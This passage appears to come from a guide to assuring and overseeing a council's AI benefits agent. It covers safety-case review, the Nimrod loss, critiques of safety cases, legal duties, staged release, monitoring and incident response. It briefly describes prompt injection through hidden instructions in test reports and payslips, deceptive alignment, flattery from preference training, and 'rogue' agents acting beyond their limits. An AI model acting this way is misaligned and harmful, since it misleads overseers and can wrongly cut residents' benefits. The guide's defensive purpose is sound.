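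The Moorfields trial should give better evidence of accuracy than the 2024 study, because doctors will examine every patient soon after the call. If a third of the 800 patients needed review and Dora caught 94% of them, the confidence interval would run from about 90% to 96%. The results for each language would be much less certain. With 80 patients per language, only about 26 in each group would need review, and even if Dora caught all 26 who spoke Polish, its true miss rate in Polish could be as high as 11%.

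## Reviewing the safety case and deciding whether to deploy

The team that wrote the benefits agent's safety case has worked on it for months and knows which answer the council hopes for. Before the chief executive accepts the remaining risk, someone who didn't help build the agent or write the safety case should review the case. The reviewer recommends that the council release the agent, release it with conditions, or hold it back.

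### The reviewer's procedure

The reviewer first compares the top claim with the service residents will use. The claim covers housing benefit, in three languages, while an officer is on duty, so the reviewer checks the live system against each of these conditions, and also checks its model version, tools and permissions. If the chat window stays open at weekends, when no officer works, the council must either close it at those times or change the claim. A changed claim needs evidence about conversations with no officer available.

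Next, the reviewer writes down what each piece of evidence shows and compares it with the claim it is meant to support. A full case might cite 40 items, and if 4 are faulty, a random sample of 10 will miss all of the faulty ones about 30% of the time. It is safer to check every item that supports a claim about critical or catastrophic hazards and to sample only the rest.

To find missing hazards, the reviewer should talk to officers, telephone staff and tenants before reading the council's list, because it is hard to notice what a list lacks after reading it. An officer might mention a father and son who share a name and an address, and whose claims the agent could confuse. For each claim in the safety case, the reviewer also asks how it could be false even if all the evidence is true, and treats any answer as a new defeater.

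The reviewer then repeats some tests. The safety case reports 10 wrong changes in 500, or 2%. Suppose the reviewer writes 50 new test changes from the same description of residents' requests, and the agent gets 4 wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of four or more errors would be only about 2%. The original test was probably too easy, or the agent has changed since.

One defeater is still open when the council makes its decision, because the supplier of the program that reads scanned letters has not allowed a test. The reviewer might recommend releasing the agent in one district with uploads switched off until the supplier agrees to a test, which would also narrow the top claim. Finally, the council records its decision, including who accepted the risk, the version of the agent, the conditions, and any dissent in the dissenter's own words. If the equalities lead thinks 500 changes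 are too few to compare languages, the record should include that objection and the chief executive's reply.

Some warning signs are visible on a first reading.

| Warning sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A supplier's report on the model, offered as evidence about the deployed agent | The supplier tested neither the council's tools and permissions nor its officers |
| "No successful attacks", with no account of the testers' access and time | A weak test gives the same result |
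| "No failures", with no number of trials | After 30 clean trials, the error rate could still be almost 10% |
| "A person approves every action", with no measured catch rate | Officers may approve changes without reading them |
| Results older than the current model, instructions or tools | The team tested a different agent |
| No open or accepted doubts | The authors probably did not look for any |
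| A launch date announced before the review | The reviewer is under pressure to agree |

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (UK government, 2009).

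The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had created this danger by fitting the original duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979, and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

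The safety case should have exposed the danger. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

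BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how much work it had left undone. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, accepted the work, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

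Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork, even though a hot-air duct had ruptured in another Nimrod in November 2004. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he added that staff at the Nimrod's home base, including engineers, had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

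QinetiQ's part is the most relevant to a council that plans to hire a reviewer. QinetiQ was the project's independent adviser, but its independence did not help because it did not read the evidence. A council should ask its reviewer for working notes that show which files the reviewer opened, which tests they repeated and what they could not confirm.

### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. One of her main objections, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts, is confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. Even an honest team that can analyse a test in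 five reasonable ways may settle on the most favourable one without noticing that it had a choice.

There is also little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson calls this statement bold in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because several industries adopted them after disasters and were dangerous to begin with. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development. But they take confirmation bias seriously and point out that one could ask whether any safety activity works.

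A proper trial of whether safety cases reduce accidents would be hard to run. Suppose 1 in 100 projects without a safety case has a serious accident, and safety cases halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4,700 projects with safety cases and 4,700 similar ones without. Until there is better evidence, a council should give an agent no credit for having a safety case, and judge only the evidence and reasoning in it.

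A third criticism is that safety cases turn into paperwork. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults he found in military safety cases. Consultants who had never seen the aircraft produced long documents to justify their invoices, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and argued that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He also warns that diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation can run to several yards and give false comfort. Similar complaints had come up at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

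Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the military write its own, keep them short, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases" to remind people that they exist to manage risk. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*. It later rejected risk cases, as Feakins and colleagues note, but a council can follow the rest of his advice whichever name it uses.

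Defenders of safety cases have three main answers to the charge of bias. One is independent review, which helps only if the reviewer actually checks the case. Another is to argue by eliminating doubts. The authors list reasons why a claim could be false, called defeaters, and become more confident as they remove each one, which gives them a reason to look for bad news. But it would be a mistake to measure confidence by counting the defeaters answered. The council's list for the payment branch has five defeaters. It has answered two, accepted two and left one open. If the authors added five trivial defeaters and answered them all, the share answered would rise from 2 out of 5 to 7 out of 10, but the agent would be no safer.

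The third answer is for the safety case's authors to state how confident they are. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) would attach probabilities only to cases whose logic is already sound, mainly for less critical systems and for judging the doubts that remain. Suppose the council's reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims that support the payment branch. The reviewer can then be at least 80% sure that all four are true (4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.80). The calculation shows that the branch is weaker than any single claim in it. But the 95% is a judgement, and the case authors' bias can affect it as easily as their choice of evidence.

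### The critique of safety cases for AI models

AI developers justify using safety cases partly by citing their record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant to AI only if developers also adopt the methods behind it, and they find that developers often leave out established practice. They object to the focus on the moment of release and to proposals that treat the first stage of a model's training as a separate case, since decisions made then affect every later stage. Another proposal would turn arguments from safety cases into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that safety cases were meant to provide.

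The paper's own example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated setting. It divides this claim by two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but pursues others, and output that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the example gives separate arguments about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

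To reduce weapons risks, the developer first filters dangerous information out of the training data. Because filtering cannot remove everything, the developer then trains the model to refuse requests for this information and measures how many hours testers need to get past the model's safeguards. The developer also checks users' identities and monitors the model's output after release. The risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects of the controls. For example, training a model on human preferences can make it more likely to flatter users.

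The example shows how a developer could connect these controls in one argument, but its results are placeholders such as "an X% decrease", so it cannot show whether any real model would pass. It also does not specify how large X would need to be.

Developers can point to work that meets part of the criticism. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss managing risk throughout a system's life, and that a later paper by Hilton and colleagues covers some steps during development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection. He thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to cases written merely to confirm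 a decision.

A council cannot control how a developer trained its model, so it depends on the developer's evidence for that part of the safety case. But it chooses the agent's tools, permissions and approval rules. If the council starts its safety case before it buys anything, it can still reject a design that would be hard to defend.

### AI models as reviewers

Reviewing a large safety case takes a lot of expert time. A single air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and cite almost 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The standard procedure for human reviewers has four stages: understand the argument, check that it uses the notation correctly, check that it gives enough detail to judge, and try to defeat it. Reviewers who must first find the argument in hundreds of pages may never get beyond assessing how it is presented.

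Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and gave them to four AI models as instructions for reviewing cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 second best, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real faults, but they also made things up and wrote comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

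Those models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. The study scored the reviews on whether they were coherent, useful and informative, but did not measure the share of serious faults that a model misses. A council could measure that share by planting faults in a copy of its own safety case. If the model found 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 44% to 97%, so ten faults would be too few to justify relying on the model.

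An AI reviewer is well suited to tedious checks, such as whether every test report covers the current model version. Like the AI judges in the reliability tests, it should not be built on the same model as the agent. It also reads documents that suppliers wrote, so it is open to prompt injection. For example, a test report could contain a hidden instruction to find no faults. A person should therefore read the original evidence for every critical claim, even if the AI reviewer reports no problems.

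### Who should do the work

The assessments need different skills, and each needs protection from the people who want the agent to launch.

| Work | Skills | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Attacking online services and AI agents | Testers did not build the agent or its defences |
| Reliability assurance | Benefit rules, test design, statistics | Officers write the expected answers before they see the agent's |
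| Fairness assurance | Statistics, equality law, fluent Somali and Polish | The team reports to the equalities lead |
| Harm evaluation | Welfare advice, interviewing, service planning, experience of claiming benefits | The team can publish findings the project dislikes |
| Writing the safety case | Knowledge of the service, safety argument | Council staff write it, with specialist help |
| Reviewing the safety case | Enough of all the above to question each team | The reviewer reports to the chief executive, and their fee does not depend on the verdict |

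The council's own staff should write the case because they have to act on it later, and people outside the project should review it. In established industries, the developer prepares and checks the case, and a certification authority decides whether to accept it. No such authority exists for a council's AI agent, so the council has to separate these roles itself. A small council could exchange reviewers with a neighbouring one.

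### What a buyer should demand

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) suggests that suppliers should be able to explain how they limit an agent's permissions and outside connections, and which actions need human approval. Explanations alone aren't enough for a safety case, so the council should also require:

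- permission to attack the whole agent, including components from other companies
- the full results of the supplier's own tests, with the number of cases, the failures and the model version
- a list of known limitations and failures
- notice before any change to the model, and time to retest
- complete logs of the agent's actions, in a form the council can search
- prompt reports of security incidents, including those at other customers
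- a way to switch the agent off without the supplier's help

A supplier may refuse some of this, citing commercial secrecy. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales held that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty because they had not checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially secret, but the court held that the police could not delegate their duty to the manufacturer. If a supplier will not allow a test that the safety case needs, the council should remove that component or buy from someone else.

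### Legal duties

Some legal duties apply to more than one of these three areas: security testing, trust and safety assurance (which covers reliability and fairness), and harm evaluation.

| Assessment | EU AI Act | US federal agencies | UK public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Article 15: cybersecurity | Testing before deployment | Data protection law: security of personal data |
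| Reliability assurance | Article 15: accuracy and robustness | Testing before deployment | No general duty specific to AI |
| Fairness assurance | Article 10: bias in data | Impact assessment, including civil rights | Public sector equality duty |
| Harm evaluation | Article 9: risk management; Article 27: effects on fundamental rights | Impact assessment, human oversight and appeals | Data protection impact assessment |

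The EU's AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits as high-risk, so an EU city with a similar agent would probably have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. These were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Articles 9, 10, 15 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities and put into service before the 2027 date must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly after the 2027 date.

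Articles 9, 10 and 15 mainly bind the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. A city that builds an agent on a purchased model can therefore become a provider. Under Article 25 as amended, the city must then have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs. If a customer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk use, so a buyer should look for such a clause before signing.

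Article 10 covers the data used to develop and test a system. Balanced data does not guarantee equal service, so the city still has to compare outcomes between groups. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has let deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Article 4a does not require them to look for bias.

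Compliance with Article 15 may also be weaker evidence of security than it seems. Under certain conditions, a system that meets the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for digital products now automatically counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The city would still need to test whether a hidden instruction in a letter can make its agent file a false change.

Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to describe before first use whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The July amendments let these deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, but that assessment would not normally cover harms such as a tenant missing the rent because the agent correctly filed a new job.

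The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide human oversight and offer appeals. The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Agencies had a year to comply, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind cities or states.

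Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, and companies take part in government testing of frontier models voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make them share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. He also said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute access to their recent main models before release.

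Pressure for a law grew after AI agents attacked real systems during tests that summer. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's rules, including no legal powers to obtain models, no independent checks of developers' safety claims, and no mandatory incident reporting. In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing and warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

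Any future law would have to specify whether it covers only the model or also an agent with its tools, passwords and network access. If it covered only the model, the council would still have to test the benefits agent itself.

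## Keeping the findings valid after release

The council's evidence comes from testing one version of the benefits agent before many residents had used it. Releasing the agent in stages limits the harm if that evidence is wrong. The council then has to retest after changes, watch for signs that a claim in the safety case no longer holds, respond to incidents, and be ready to switch the agent off.

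### Staged release: Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Fixed rules called hard stops prevent it from prescribing to minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

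| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every reported side effect |

These details come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

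If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3% by the rule of three. After 500 error-free prescriptions, the bound is 0.6%, which could still mean 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients.

The pilot can still move to the next stage if physicians disagree with up to 5% of the system's prescriptions, provided there are no missed hard stops or serious adverse events and the state approves the move in writing. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet that limit, but they are consistent with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

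"No missed hard stops" is also weaker than it sounds, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can show whether the system misses any. If 10 of the first 100 applicants were pregnant or had severe acne, and the system stopped all 10, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients.

Utah has corrected a similar weakness in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot was originally going to move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, so a drug group with only ten could have advanced. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 in each group.

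The third stage relies on a small sample. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 of them are wrong. A random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing all 10.

### What the physicians' reviews would miss

The reviewing physicians presumably see the same photographs and answers as the system. If a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, the system and the physicians will probably make the same mistake, and the record will show agreement. A treatment may irritate the skin weeks later, and a patient who stops using it may never report the problem. The reviews also can't capture harms from missed appointments, where a dermatologist might have noticed a suspicious mole in person.

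Errors affecting small groups can also go undetected. If only 5 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, correct prescriptions for all 5 are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% for that group. People without a smartphone don't appear in the figures.

The reviews also provide almost no evidence about attacks, because ordinary patients don't attack the system. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Yet an outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", a group that does not include attackers.

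The council can stage its own release by gradually expanding what the agent may do without approval, as well as the number of residents it serves. In the first stage, officers in one district approve every change the agent proposes, including changes of address. In the second, officers approve changes that affect a payment before they are made and review the others afterwards. In the third, officers review only a sample of those other changes, and the council adds more districts.

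Each language should advance separately. If the district has 40 Somali conversations a month, it will take seven and a half months to reach 300, so Somali speakers may stay in the first stage long after English speakers have left it. The council can shorten the wait with extra test cases, but it shouldn't count English conversations as evidence of how well the agent works in Somali.

### Changes that reopen an assessment

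| Change | Security testing | Trust and safety assurance | Harm evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat old attacks and write new ones | Repeat all tasks in every language | Repeat misuse tests and check that residents still understand the answers |
| New tool | Test its permissions and every new route for hostile text | Test tasks that use it, including when it fails | Trace what its actions do to people |
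| New data source | Plant hostile text in it | Test the answers that depend on it | Reopen if it changes what residents are told or whose data the agent sees |
| New user group | Attack in its language and through its means of access | Compare its results with other groups' | Consult its members and trace new harms |
| New attack published | Try it and adapt it to the agent | Reopen only if the council changes the agent in response | Reopen if the attack could cause a harm not yet on the register |

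Several of these rows concern changes by a supplier, which the council may not hear about. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), an operating model for UK public bodies, forbids "silent updates" and requires a record of every model change. It sorts services into four risk tiers and puts benefits triage in the second highest. When a supplier changes the model used by a service in that tier, the public body should pause the affected part until it has tested the new version. The top tier covers vulnerable groups, and the benefits agent arguably belongs there. After a model change in that tier, the public body should halt the whole service until the accountable owner signs off.

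Utah applies a similar rule to the procedures around its acne pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval from all parties for any amendment to the company's safety protocol.

A retest should compare individual tasks as well as totals. Suppose the old model handled 392 of 400 tasks correctly and the new one handles 390. The total has dropped by only two, but the new model may have fixed six of the eight old failures and introduced eight new ones. If all eight new failures concern self-employed income and recur in repeated runs, the update has made the service worse for self-employed residents.

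Small changes need checks too. For higher-risk services, CDDO recommends that a review board approve even a reworded prompt, and that the new version go to a small share of users first. If 5% of the benefits agent's 20,000 monthly conversations use the new version, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has about a 63% chance of appearing in the first month. A month without faults is therefore only modest reassurance about faults that rare.

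### Monitoring tied to claims

Response times and satisfaction scores can look healthy while tenants lose money. To choose more useful measures, the council goes through the safety case and asks what staff would see first if each claim were false. It sets a limit for each measure before launch and decides who must act when the agent breaches it. The measures for the payment branch of the safety case might be these.

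| Claim | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1: No payment falls before notice and an officer's check | Payments that fell without a delivered notice or a logged approval | 0 |
| 1.2: An attacker cannot cut a payment before the resident can object | Payments cut this way, in live use or in new attack tests every quarter | 0 |
| 1.3: Ordinary errors cause at most 15 wrongful cuts a month, with no much higher rate in any language | Wrong changes that officers reject, and planted errors they catch, by language | 25 rejections a month; 70% of planted errors caught |
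| 1.4: Correct changes do not leave tenants without rent money | Tenants who miss a rent payment within 30 days of a correct change | No more often than when officers file the change |

Claim 1.2 needs scheduled attacks because a month without a detected attack may mean only that nobody tried, or that nobody noticed.

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a paper from doctoral research at the University of Portsmouth, recommends treating the first weeks of live service as a separate phase, in which staff record what normal operation looks like. In its example, a department that uses AI to route incoming letters records the mix of letters, the routing accuracy and the time each letter takes to reach a handler, and then sets alert thresholds. This baseline makes later changes easier to notice. But if the agent is already failing Somali speakers in its first weeks, staff will record that failure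 as normal, so the thresholds should come from the safety case.

The safety case's forecast for claim 1.3 is 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them wrong, with officers rejecting 15 of the wrong ones and missing 5. The council can count the rejections but not the missed errors. If rejections average 15 a month, chance alone will produce 25 or more in only about 1% of months, so 25 is a reasonable alarm level. Six or fewer is about equally unlikely and should also trigger a check, because officers may have stopped reading the changes.

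Suppose officers reject 40 wrong changes in the fourth month and still catch 75% of planted errors. The agent has then made about 53 wrong changes (40 / 0.75), and about 13 have reached residents' payments. That estimate is below the limit of 15, though too close to be sure the limit has been met. But the agent's error rate has risen from 2% to about 5%, so the test result behind claim 1.3 no longer describes the service. The council marks claim 1.3 as unsupported, along with claim 1 above it. Claims 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 remain supported for now, since nothing suggests that the payment hold has failed.

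Rechecking approved changes would find the problem more slowly. If the council randomly rechecked 200 a month, it would expect to find one error in a normal month and three when wrongful cuts reach 15. With an alarm set at four errors, it would miss a rate that high in about two months out of three.

### When something goes wrong

Suppose most of the 40 rejected changes come from payslips issued by one payroll company. The agent may be misreading a new layout, or a fraudster may be adding hidden instructions to the payslips. The council has to act before it knows the cause.

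It first contains the problem by switching off the agent's filing tool, while letting the agent keep answering questions. If staff can't tell which part of the agent is causing harm, they should switch off the whole agent. Returning to an earlier model version helps only if the model changed, and here it didn't.

Before anyone resets or repairs the system, staff preserve the agent's action logs, its instructions, the model version and the affected case records. They also keep the original payslip files residents uploaded, since a printed copy would lose any hidden text. The council asks its suppliers to keep their logs too.

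The council should help the people affected without waiting for the investigation. Officers recheck every change based on that company's payslips, because many of the roughly 13 affected tenants may not have complained. They repay the missing benefit and tell landlords that the council caused the shortfall. If the agent has disclosed an address to a violent ex-partner, an officer should phone the resident immediately. The council may also have to report the breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours.

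Suppliers may try to use their terms of service to avoid responsibility for such harm. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health forbids this for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, and a council can ask for a similar clause.

Investigators then work out which assessment should have found the cause. They rerun the case on an isolated copy, using a payslip with the same layout and figures but no hidden text. If the error disappears, security testing should have found the cause. If the agent still misreads the wage, reliability assurance should have found it, and so should fairness assurance if the company's employees are mostly Somali speakers. If the agent followed its specification and a tenant was still harmed, the case goes to harm evaluation. The team responsible for that assessment should find out why its tests missed the problem.

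In this example the agent still misreads the clean payslip, so the cause is the new layout. The council changes the system to pass unfamiliar layouts to an officer, and tests the change with payslips that are new to the agent. It adds "payslip layouts change without warning" to the safety case as a defeater and records the response. The chief executive must accept the remaining risk again before the filing tool is switched back on.

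### The US agencies' ten practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out the ten voluntary practices that Townsend reported for incidents with "rogue AI agents" and groups them into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place; 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them |
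| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the unwanted activity and stop it |
| Recover | 7. Confirm that the agent is contained, and tighten the limits, before restarting it |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Make information public |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The agencies advise organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They also recommend drills, severity scores, and attention to near misses as well as incidents. For the council, a near miss might be the case system blocking an unconfirmed change that the agent tried to file.

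The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits. They count prompt injection as an instruction, so the definition excludes an agent that obeys a hidden sentence in a letter. It could include an agent that files a house move without confirmation when the resident had only mentioned moving as a hypothetical. The council therefore needs a procedure that covers both cases.

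Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". This is partly unfair, because the eighth practice concerns affected parties and the second includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary and address the organisations that run agents, so someone harmed by another organisation's agent depends on that organisation to follow them. A council also owes its residents more than coordination, since a tenant who has lost benefit needs the money back.

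### Learning from live service

The council may fix its payslip problem while a neighbouring council with the same supplier keeps making the same error. Guidance on AI does little to help public bodies pass on such lessons. *Beyond the Questionnaire* compares four frameworks that UK departments often encounter: the US AI Risk Management Framework, the OECD AI Principles, the EU AI Act and the UK's AI Playbook. All four cover the period before deployment in detail, but their coverage of live operation varies. Three offer little on setting a baseline at launch, and none adequately specifies how lessons from operation should reach later designs, purchases and other departments.

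One person coded the frameworks, so another reader might classify some provisions differently. The comparison examines only what the documents contain, and departments may do more than these documents require. CDDO's operating model, which was not one of the four frameworks compared, already includes live dashboards and a review after each incident. The paper does not test whether its proposals would improve results.

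Utah has a mechanism of this kind. Companies in its pilots send the state monthly reports, and the state's AI office reports its findings to the legislature every year. UK councils could start more simply by sending each other a short account of every serious incident, with the cause, the test that missed it and the fix. They should remove residents' details and keep confidential any attacks that work.

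### When to withdraw the agent

The council should decide before launch what would make it withdraw the agent. A breach of a limit that allows no exceptions, such as a payment falling without notice, should immediately stop the agent from filing changes. The council should withdraw the agent entirely if it can't find the cause of a serious harm, if a claim fails again after a fix, or if a supplier refuses a retest that the safety case needs.

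Under CDDO's defaults, a service in the tier that includes benefits triage must pause if its accuracy falls below 92% or the gap between protected groups exceeds 5 percentage points. If the benefits agent failed 9% of Somali conversations and 2.5% of the rest, as in the earlier example, it would have to pause because the gap would be 6.5 points. But 92% accuracy would still allow 1,600 wrong results a month, so the council should keep its stricter 97% target.

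It also matters who can stop an agent. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board could only recommend suspension. The state's AI office can end a pilot at any time, but its aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. The council should let the duty officer and the head of each assessment pause the agent on their own authority. Restarting it should require the chief executive's approval and an independent check of the fix.

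Residents still need a service while the agent is off. Suppose the telephone team receives 4,000 calls a month with the agent running, and one in ten of the agent's 20,000 monthly conversations becomes a call when it stops. The team then has 6,000 calls to answer. Ten officers who can each take 600 calls a month could answer them all, but six would leave 2,400 unanswered. If the council has cut the team to six, it may feel unable to withdraw even a dangerous agent. It therefore needs to keep enough trained staff or have a tested arrangement to borrow them.

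While the agent is off, a web form can take simple changes of address. Officers should deal first with residents who face eviction or violence. Somali and Polish speakers need interpreters. The council should also extend its reporting deadlines so that nobody loses benefit because they couldn't report a change.
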